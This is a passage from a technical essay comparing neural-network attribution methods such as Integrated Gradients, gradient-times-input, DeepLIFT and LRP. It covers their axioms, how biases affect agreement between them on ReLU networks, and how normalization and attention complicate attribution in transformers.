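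**Symmetric monotonicity** compares scores per unit of change. If one model's slope in feature $i$ is at most another model's slope in feature $j$ throughout the box, then feature $i$'s score divided by $x_i - x'_i$ must not exceed feature $j$'s score divided by $x_j - x'_j$. An unchanged feature must score zero. The two features can also belong to the same model. When the output depends only on the sum of the features, all the slopes are equal, so the scores per unit must be equal too. Symmetric monotonicity therefore implies proportionality on analytic models. Covering ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or restating the axiom with small finite changes instead of derivatives.

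**The rule for products of powers** divides credit among the features in proportion to their exponents. For $z_1^{100}z_2$, with a zero baseline and both inputs equal to 2, feature 1 gets 100/101 of the credit. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive because feature 1 appears in the product 100 times. The continuity condition from the previous section extends the rule from polynomials to other analytic models.

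But the number of times a feature enters a product depends on how one describes the feature. Suppose a model computes $z_1^2z_2$, where $z_1$ is the side of a square. If the input is the square's area $u = z_1^2$ instead, the model becomes $uz_2$. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients changes from $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, although the prediction and the object described are the same. Ward and colleagues point out that nonlinear transformations of individual features don't change Baseline Shapley's attributions, because the method uses only each feature's baseline and input values. Affine scale invariance guarantees this for Integrated Gradients only when the transformations are linear.

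Integrated Gradients has the advantage when one mixes features instead. *Interpretability*, a forum post about attribution to the activations inside a network layer, argues that only the straight-line path is consistent under coordinate transformations. A straight line stays straight under a linear change of coordinates, but an edge path generally stops following the edges of the new box. This argument is stronger for hidden activations, where the choice of axes may be arbitrary, than for input features such as age and income.

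Sarpong and Commey overstate the case when they conclude that each characterization of Integrated Gradients "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". The symmetry result restricts the class to single paths, which excludes Baseline Shapley by definition, but the other results start from every method that depends on the model, the input and the baseline. None of them assumes a straight line. Their main limitation is that each needs at least one axiom that few people would call self-evident. For example, the rule for products of powers is the formula that Integrated Gradients gives for those products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest using the distinctive axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is appropriate.

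### Choosing a path for other reasons

Researchers also choose paths for reasons the axioms don't mention. One is to avoid inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behavior is unreliable. In experiments with missing data, Ward and colleagues found that Baseline Shapley, averaged over many baselines, can give less consistent scores than a straight-line method. They attribute this to Baseline Shapley's edge paths, which stray further from the data, and recommend the straight line unless there is a more meaningful choice. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight lines can also give flawed attributions. They replace them with geodesics, the shortest paths under a different measure of distance.

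A method can also use the model's gradients to determine its path, as Guided Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey note that it remains complete but no longer preserves symmetry. Linearity is no longer guaranteed either, because the path for the sum of two models may differ from the path for each model alone. The derivation of gradient-times-input then fails at the step that adds the scores of the tangent and the remainder.

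Causal knowledge can be a reason to give up the dummy axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies models of gene expression, in which a protein called a transcription factor may control a target gene. If the model's output depends only on the target gene, the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for the transcription factor, but a biologist looking for the cause would want it to receive credit. The paper's method moves part of the target gene's path integral to the transcription factor, so the total stays correct but a feature that the model ignores can receive credit. On synthetic data with known causal effects, the method matched the accuracy of a causal version of Shapley's rule with a fraction of the computation.

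## On which ReLU networks do the methods agree with gradient-times-input?

A ReLU network is far from linear as a whole, but it is affine on each of its pieces. At any input $x$ where it has a gradient, its output is therefore

$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x + b(x).$$

The dot product $\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The local bias $b(x)$ is the intercept of the piece that contains $x$. It is constant on each piece but can change between pieces.

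### How bias terms break completeness

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ has slope 1 at $x = 3$, so gradient-times-input gives a score of 3. The output is 2 there and 0 at the zero baseline, so completeness requires a score of 2. The score is too large by 1 because it leaves out the local bias of $-1$. In the saturation example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the local bias is 1, so the score is too small by 1.

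The gradient-times-input scores add up to $f(x) - b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the intercept of the linear piece containing $x$. Completeness with a zero baseline requires $f(x) - f(0)$, so the totals match exactly when $b(x) = f(0)$. A bias on the output layer doesn't affect whether they match, because it shifts $b(x)$ and $f(0)$ by the same amount. Biases inside the ReLUs can make the totals differ, because they move kinks away from zero, and the intercept can change wherever the line from zero to $x$ crosses a kink.

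The scores leave out more biases when they cover more layers. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), which needs scores that add up at least approximately, applies gradient-times-input to hidden-layer activations. It notes that earlier work found that the scores do not add up this way between an image classifier's pixels and its output.

Biases can also make gradient-times-input scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, the score is 0. Just above it, the slope is 1 and the score is slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives a score equal to the output, which rises without a jump.

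Higher derivatives at $x$ cannot supply the missing amount, because on a ReLU network they are all zero. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, expand a model as a Taylor series at the input and describe fourteen attribution methods by how they use its terms. Gradient-times-input keeps only the first-order terms, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves. Deng and colleagues suggest using a softplus network for insight instead. In the saturation example, adding higher-order terms then recovers the missing amount only if the softplus is very smooth. The Taylor series at $x = 2$ converges at the baseline only when $\beta$ is below $\pi/\sqrt3$, or about 1.8, and diverges there for sharper versions.

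### Giving the biases their own scores

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep the gradient and give the missing amount to the biases. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, and its scores account for the whole output:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f\cdot x + \nabla_b f\cdot b,$$

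where $b$ lists all the biases in the network and $\nabla_b f$ is the gradient with respect to them. In the saturation example at $x = 2$, the input scores 0, the bias outside the ReLU scores 1 and the bias inside it scores 0. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found a discrepancy of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

The biases must include some that programmers do not call biases. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using averages stored during training, also shifts each activation by a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. An activation function other than the ReLU adds another kind of implicit bias, because its tangent at the current value generally has a nonzero intercept.

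This decomposition is exact, but it does not solve the original problem, because part of the credit goes to parameters instead of features. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the scores add up to $f(x)$, not to the change from the baseline. How the credit is divided among the biases also depends on how the function is implemented. The networks $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ compute the same function, but at $x = 2$ all the credit goes to the bias outside the ReLU in the first network and to the bias inside the ReLU in the second. Only the input scores and the total for the biases are implementation invariant.

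Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no list of feature scores can be both local and complete, so something outside the features has to receive credit. Scores are local if they are the same everywhere on a piece and depend only on its slopes and intercept, a property the paper calls weak dependence. Its version of completeness is looser than the usual one, requiring only that some formula recover $f(x)$ from the scores and the input, or $f(x) - f(x')$ from the scores at both points.

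Their Proposition 1 states that no method has both properties on all piecewise linear models. With $d$ features, a piece has $d$ slopes and an intercept, or $d + 1$ numbers, but the method returns only $d$ scores. Two different pieces must then share the same scores, so no formula can recover the output of both. This step relies on an unstated assumption that the scores change continuously with the slopes and the intercept. Otherwise a method could interleave the digits of the intercept with those of a slope and store both in one score. No sensible method does this, so the result holds in practice.

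The proof has two exceptions. In the first, the input and baseline lie on the same piece. In the second, the ReLU network has no biases, so every intercept is zero and the gradient is enough to recover the output, since $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$.

Scores can add up to the correct total but be divided incorrectly among the features, as one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples shows. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the scores at three inputs on the same piece, with a zero baseline.

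| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 6 | $(2.5, 3.5)$ | $(4.5, 1.5)$ |
| $(2, 2)$ | 8 | $(4, 4)$ | $(6, 2)$ |
| $(4, 4)$ | 16 | $(10, 6)$ | $(12, 4)$ |

Both methods always give the right total, but they divide it differently between the features. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the Integrated Gradients scores counterintuitive, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at all three inputs. Their objection is fair if the scores are meant to show what to change next, but $x_2$ does deserve more credit for producing the output at $(1.5, 1.5)$, since it had the steeper slope along two thirds of the path. (The function is discontinuous, so no ReLU network computes it, but a network could connect the two main pieces continuously without changing the slopes along the line.)

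### Without biases, the two methods coincide

The methods agree exactly with gradient-times-input only if the gradient stays the same from zero to $x$. Networks without biases have this property because they are homogeneous. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. The same is true of matrix multiplication, convolution, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling. A network built from these parts therefore satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$.

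Proposition 3.2 of Hesse and colleagues covers homogeneous functions of any degree $k \ge 1$, for which $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_j$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\alpha x) = \alpha^k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

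With a zero baseline, the line from baseline to input consists of the points $\alpha x$. Integrated Gradients is therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\,d\alpha = \frac1k\;x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

For a ReLU network without biases, $k = 1$ and the methods are identical. For $z_1z_2$, $k = 2$, which is why gradient-times-input gave $(1,1)$ and Integrated Gradients gave $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. For $z_1^2z_2$, $k = 3$, and they gave $(2,1)$ and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Both methods rank the features the same way for every $k$.

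*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the division by $k$. After the paper linearizes the rest, the layers it studies multiply two linear functions of their input. Plain gradient-times-input would double the attribution each time it passed through such a layer, so the paper halves the gradient there. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a rule for products in 2016 that amounts to the same halving when the references are zero.

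Homogeneity also explains why even small biases can matter. Write $f(x; b)$ for the output of a ReLU network with biases $b$. Taking the factor $\alpha$ out of every layer gives

$$f(\alpha x;\, b) = \alpha\, f(x;\, b/\alpha).$$

Moving the input toward zero therefore changes the slopes just as enlarging the biases would with the input fixed. At $x/10$, the slopes are the same as they would be at $x$ if the biases were ten times as large. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes over all these versions of the network, while gradient-times-input uses only the version with the original biases.

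The agreement depends on the zero baseline as much as on the absence of biases, because measuring the input from a nonzero baseline is equivalent to adding biases to the first layer. In the bicycle example, $\min(z_1, z_2)$, suppose a workshop goes from two frames and one pair of wheels to one frame and three pairs of wheels. It can build one bicycle before and after, so the attributions should sum to 0. Along the straight line between the two inputs, wheels are the bottleneck for the first third of the way and frames for the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives $(-\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. Gradient-times-input with the same baseline gives $(-1, 0)$, which sums to $-1$.

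The identity also depends on which output the analyst explains. It applies to the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives one class the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the output of a network without biases. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input still divide the credit for this probability in the same proportions, but their totals differ because the conversion to probabilities saturates even without biases. When $s = 10$, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.49995 and the gradient-times-input scores to 0.00045, about 1,100 times less.

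### The measured gap on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalize a model for relying on unwanted features. Averaging many gradients at every training step is slow. They measured 1.12 seconds per step for a method with 32 gradient samples, compared with 0.0086 seconds for gradient-times-input. They trained three ImageNet classifiers, each with and without biases, and compared gradient-times-input with Integrated Gradients on the validation images. They used a ResNet-50 variant without normalization layers because those layers would have introduced implicit biases.

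| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Mean relative difference with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The paper attributes the small remaining differences between the methods to approximating the integral numerically.

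To calculate the mean relative difference, Hesse and colleagues divided the gap between each pixel's two scores by the size of its Integrated Gradients score, then averaged over pixels and images. A method that gave every pixel zero would have a difference of 100%, and gradient-times-input on the ordinary VGG16 was hardly closer to Integrated Gradients than that. However, pixels with tiny Integrated Gradients scores can dominate the average, and halving every score would produce a difference of 50% without changing the ranking of the pixels. We can therefore conclude that the scores differ greatly in size, but not that the two methods highlight different parts of the image.

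Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite this study by Hesse and colleagues, and work by Ancona and colleagues, as showing in theory and experiment that common methods behave like gradient-times-input on deep ReLU networks. They present their Theorem 2.1 as a generalization of that observation. But the study by Hesse and colleagues supports the observation only for networks without biases. For ordinary ReLU networks, Hesse and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients produces a very different attribution from gradient-times-input.

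Hesse and colleagues reduced image contrast by multiplying each normalized image by a factor below 1. The AlexNet without biases kept its accuracy, because scaling the input scales all logits equally and leaves their order unchanged. The ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate as the contrast fell. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over these same faded images, from zero up to the input, so on an ordinary network it uses images that the network classifies less well.

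Removing the biases can lower accuracy by more than one would expect from the 2021 figures. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists a ResNet-50 without batch normalization at 75.81% accuracy with biases and 73.51% without them. This 2.3-point loss is on a stricter measure, which counts only the model's first guess. A network without biases must also output zero for a zero input. The 2021 paper recommends first checking whether the model can do without biases.

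### ε-LRP and DeepLIFT

Ancona and colleagues worked out exactly how ε-LRP and DeepLIFT modify the chain rule. Where the ordinary rule uses the slope of an activation function $\sigma$ at its current input $z$, these methods use a ratio:

$$g_{\text{LRP}} = \frac{\sigma(z)}{z}, \qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}} = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the value of $z$ when the network receives the baseline. According to Propositions 1 and 2, multiplying the modified gradient by the input gives ε-LRP, and multiplying it by the difference between input and baseline gives DeepLIFT with its standard Rescale rule.

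The first part of Proposition 3 is that ε-LRP equals gradient-times-input on every ReLU network, with or without biases, which Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved in 2016. This holds because a ReLU's $\sigma(z)/z$ equals its slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. The second part covers networks without biases whose activation functions satisfy $\sigma(0) = 0$. A zero baseline then makes every $\bar z$ zero, so ε-LRP and DeepLIFT use the same ratio and are equal.

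The proof omits ε, a small number that the method adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. In practice ε can be large, and the equivalence with gradient-times-input does not cover those cases. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, benchmarks versions with ε equal to 0.5 and 2. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, the rule as Ancona and colleagues write it gives $3 \cdot 2/(2 + \varepsilon)$, which is 3 when ε is negligible, 2.4 when it is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is 2.

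DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of the activation function between the baseline and current values of its input, so the method is a fast approximation to Integrated Gradients. The two methods are identical on a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, even with biases. The input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the current input, so averaging the ReLU's slope along that line gives DeepLIFT's ratio. This argument fails with two hidden layers because the input to a second-layer ReLU no longer changes at a constant rate.

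The table illustrates the difference by comparing six methods on $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1)$ and on the same network without its biases, at the input $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline.

| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient-times-input | $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| ε-LRP, negligible ε | $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
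| DeepLIFT | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Baseline Shapley | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Occlusion-1 (one feature set to zero at a time) | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |

On an ordinary ReLU network, gradient-times-input and ε-LRP agree exactly with each other, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT often agree approximately with each other. Ancona and colleagues' theory links the two pairs only for networks that have no biases or behave linearly. Without biases, all four methods give the same attributions.

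### The Sensitivity-n test

Proposition 4 concerns what Ancona and colleagues call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their scores add up to the drop in output from setting all $n$ to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

The proposition states that the methods compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, in which case they all agree. The "only if" half is too strong. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is not linear, yet every method in the comparison gives feature $j$ the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$ and satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect, when both are removed, differs from the sum of their separate effects. If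 a method satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ at every input, the features cannot interact, so the model must be a sum of one-feature functions.

Since no method can have the property on a typical network, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes to having it. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the Pearson correlation between a set's total score and the drop in output after removing it. (A correlation of 1 means the two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line.) They averaged over about a thousand inputs per dataset and varied $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features. They tested small networks for handwritten digits with four different activation functions, a small network for color photographs, the larger Inception V3, and two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

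Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had very similar results on most tasks. The exception was a recurrent network for film reviews, which multiplies activations together. The version of DeepLIFT tested is not complete on such products. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, it gives scores of 1 and 1, which sum to 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

ε-LRP matched gradient-times-input on ReLU networks, as Proposition 3 requires, but failed with sigmoid and softplus activations. Both functions are positive at zero, so $\sigma(z)/z$ can become enormous. For a sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. On one digit network with the activation function tanh, gradient-times-input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient methods did.

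Occlusion-1 best predicted the effect of removing very few features, but did worse as the number removed, $n$, grew. On Inception V3, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output. All methods agreed on the simpler film-review network, and their correlations were close to 1 for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues concluded that this network was nearly linear, with each word contributing regardless of its context.

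These results are from 2017 and mostly concern networks that were small even then. The test also cannot detect errors of scale, because multiplying every score by ten leaves a correlation unchanged. A method can therefore do well on the test even if its scores add up to far more or less than the total that completeness requires.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent applied studies tend to find high correlations between methods. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compared attributions for models that predict behavior from brain scans. The Pearson correlation between Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input was at least 0.9596 in each of its three best configurations. Such high correlations can be consistent with the differences of 79% to 98% on ImageNet. If gradient-times-input gave every feature a tenth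 of its Integrated Gradients score, the correlation would be 1 and the mean relative difference would be 90%.

Some of the agreement probably comes from the input factor that both methods share. The same study found that the gradient without this factor had negligible or slightly negative correlations with the methods that include it. In one configuration, its correlation with Integrated Gradients was $-0.35$. Gradient-times-input uses the same local gradient, so multiplying by the input must have changed the attributions a great deal. If feature values vary much more than gradients do, any two methods that multiply by the input will give similar attributions. The study warns that agreement between two related methods does not establish that either is faithful to the model.

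*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines at random, on detecting brief awakenings in sleep recordings. These recordings have many channels, such as the pulse. The two methods ranked the channels almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They agreed on the leading channels and differed noticeably on a few others. They could also differ on which moments within a channel mattered, especially in channels that both scored as unimportant. Both methods are designed to satisfy completeness, so this result provides little evidence about gradient-times-input.

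### When the axioms do force gradient-times-input

The identity for networks without biases turns the claim about the axioms into a theorem if the axioms are strong enough to single out Integrated Gradients. One such set, from the previous section, is linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof for this set covers ReLU networks. Combining their result with that of Hesse and colleagues gives the following.

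**Theorem.** Let $f$ be a ReLU network without biases that has a gradient at $x$, and let the baseline be zero. Then every attribution method that satisfies those five axioms gives

$$\phi_j(x, f) = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

The condition on the gradient ensures that Integrated Gradients exists. A network without biases is homogeneous, so if it has a gradient at $x$, it has the same gradient at every point between zero and $x$, and the line from zero to $x$ never runs along a kink. For methods that follow a single monotone path, affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation are enough.

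The method must satisfy the axioms on other models too, including networks with biases. For example, affine scale invariance compares a model with a copy whose features are measured from a different zero point, and this shift introduces biases and moves the baseline. The theorem would not apply to a method defined only for bias-free networks with a zero baseline.

The six axioms from 2017 do not force gradient-times-input, because Baseline Shapley satisfies them but gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ on the bicycle model, where gradient-times-input gives $(1, 0)$. However, a condition on the network can replace the more disputable axioms. If no kink cuts through the box between zero and $x$, each feature's slope is constant there. Completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity then force gradient-times-input, by the bound on slopes in the previous section. This is why Baseline Shapley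 agreed with the other methods on the small two-layer network without biases.

Image networks are unlikely to meet this condition. A first-layer ReLU without a bias switches on or off where $w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d = 0$, and this boundary avoids the interior of the box only if the nonzero products $w_jx_j$ all have the same sign. An edge-detecting filter has both positive and negative weights, so its boundary passes through the interior of the box when all pixel values are positive. On such networks, exact agreement depends on the axioms that single out Integrated Gradients.

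## Does the argument carry over to transformers?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through many layers. The features are the numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its features' scores.

Lemma 2.1 still holds for a transformer, because it needs only a gradient. The results linking Integrated Gradients to gradient-times-input do not carry over, because they require the network to be homogeneous of degree at least 1. Normalization layers, attention and smooth activation functions all break that condition.

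### Normalization has degree zero

A normalization layer keeps activations at a steady size. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by its root mean square. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and then divides by the standard deviation. If the whole input doubles, the divisor doubles too and the output stays the same. So $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, which means that the layer is homogeneous of degree 0. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

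$$\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = 0.$$

The gradient-times-input scores add up to zero, whatever the output is. For example, $f(x) = x_1/\|x\|$ has output 0.6 at $(3,4)$, where the norm is 5. The partial derivatives there are $0.128$ and $-0.096$, so the scores are $(0.384, -0.384)$.

Real LayerNorm layers add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the total score is not exactly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that passing through LayerNorm multiplies the total by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total remains.

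The total attribution over a whole transformer need not be zero, since most transformers add each layer's output to a running sum that bypasses the normalization. But it can still be badly wrong. Ali and colleagues found that the total was almost anticorrelated with the output in a transformer that classifies handwritten digits.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline fails in a different way. For a homogeneous function of degree $k$, it gives gradient-times-input divided by $k$, which is undefined here because $k = 0$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$, so its integral over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is infinite. Adding $\varepsilon$ under the square root makes the integral finite, but the scores then depend on $\varepsilon$. The table uses $f(x) = x_1/\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \varepsilon}$ at $(3,4)$ with a zero baseline.

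| Method | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | $(0.384, -0.384)$ | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $(3.75, -3.15)$ | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ | $(6.41, -5.81)$ | 0.6 |
| Baseline Shapley | $(0.8, -0.2)$ | 0.6 |
| Gradient-times-input, norm held constant | $(0.6, 0)$ | 0.6 |

Integrated Gradients is complete in both rows, but changing a numerical safeguard that has no visible effect on the output nearly doubles the scores. The scores are also hard to compute accurately. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about 98% of the rise in output happens in the first thousandth of the line from zero to the input. Taking the gradient at the midpoints of 50 equal steps misses that stretch and gives scores of about $(2.26, -2.26)$, which add up to almost zero.

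Baseline Shapley avoids this difficulty because it uses only outputs. It also explains the negative score, since a larger $x_2$ reduces the output. The curvature bound doesn't help determine how much these methods can differ, because the curvature near zero exceeds 800,000 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

A nonzero baseline avoids the problem as long as the line from it to the input stays well away from zero. Researchers who study language models often use a second prompt as the baseline.

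### Attention and smooth activation functions

Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens. An attention head's output for one token is a weighted average $y = \sum_i p_i x_i$, whose weights $p_i$ also depend on the input. The head multiplies the token that is collecting information, called the query, with each of the others to get match scores $q_i$. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

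To see the effect on attribution, let the tokens be the single numbers $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the query be $x' = 1$ (not a baseline here), and the match scores be $q_i = x_ix'$. The weight on $x_1$ and the output are both $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$. Gradient-times-input gives 0.928 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 0.197 to the query. These add up to 1.124, about 54% more than the output.

The excess comes from attention multiplying activations together. Doubling every token, including the query, quadruples the match scores, so the attention weights shift toward the tokens that match best. Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the excess for one output as twice the covariance between the match scores and the tokens, under the weights $p_i$. In the example, this is $2 \times 0.197 \approx 0.393$. They state the result for centered inputs, but differentiating $f(\alpha x)$ with respect to $\alpha$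 shows that it holds without centering.

The third component is the activation function. Many language models replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.731 but the slope is 0.928, so the score is again too large. Many models also use gated layers, which multiply the SiLU of one linear function of the input by a second linear function. As with $z_1z_2$, this product tends to double the total.

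### Holding factors constant

Ali and colleagues proposed fixing this by treating the attention weights and normalization factors as constants when computing the gradient. This doesn't change the model's output, and the programmer only has to exclude those quantities from differentiation. The scores then have the correct total in both examples. In the normalization example, $f$ becomes $x_1/5$, and the scores are $(0.6, 0)$. In the attention example, the output becomes $0.731\,x_1 + 0.269\,x_2$, so $x_1$ scores 0.731 and the query scores 0.

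The same trick works for SiLU if we hold $\sigma(z)$ constant. It amounts to the identity rule, which passes an activation's whole score back to its input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), this step was missing from early transformer versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of backward-passing methods that includes ε-LRP.

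If we hold enough factors constant, the network becomes affine in its input. Every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity then gives exactly gradient-times-input. The strong claim therefore holds again, but only for this frozen network, which agrees with the real model at just one input.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the normalization factors, attention weights and nonlinear parts of the activation functions in several open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Multiplying the frozen derivatives by the input embeddings reproduced the final embedding with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, or $10^{-3}$ at lower numerical precision. The ordinary derivatives did not reproduce it. The method worked on models as large as a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

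The close match confirms the algebra but is weak evidence that the scores are good explanations. These models use linear layers without biases, so holding everything nonlinear constant leaves a linear function that must reproduce the output. Freezing either factor of $x_1x_2$ also gives a linear function that reproduces the product. Golden also points out that the frozen derivatives can be extremely different at a nearby input.

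Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that freezing attention weights gives no credit to the tokens that determine them. Their method, also called AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors and passes some of it back through the softmax. Softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so they let a built-in bias absorb part of the credit. They still treat normalization factors as constant, and derive this choice from a Taylor expansion around zero. The scores add up to the output minus what the biases absorb.

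Anthropic's attribution graphs apply frozen gradients inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. The weight of an arrow from one unit to another is the first unit's activation times the derivative of the second unit's input with respect to that activation, with attention weights and normalization factors held constant. The weights of the arrows into a unit add up to its input before the activation function, so completeness holds for each unit separately.

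### The scores depend on how the network is written

Suppose a gated layer computes $x_1x_2$ and the analyst freezes the gate, $x_1$, treating it as a constant. At $(1,1)$ the scores are $(0,1)$. If the layer used $x_2$ as the gate instead, it would compute the same function, but the scores would be $(1,0)$, which violates implementation invariance. The unequal scores also violate symmetry preservation, because the function is symmetric in the two features and their values are equal.

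Splitting the credit equally fixes this example but not longer products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies AttnLRP's rule to $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$. The rule gives $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. Deep SHAP failed on the same function for the same reason.

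The effect also appears in trained networks. You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax that classify handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The networks share their weights and compute the same function, but multiply three matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients.

The dummy axiom can fail too. Consider a network that normalizes $x_1$ and then multiplies by the norm:

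$$f(x) = \|x\|\cdot\frac{x_1}{\|x\|} = x_1.$$

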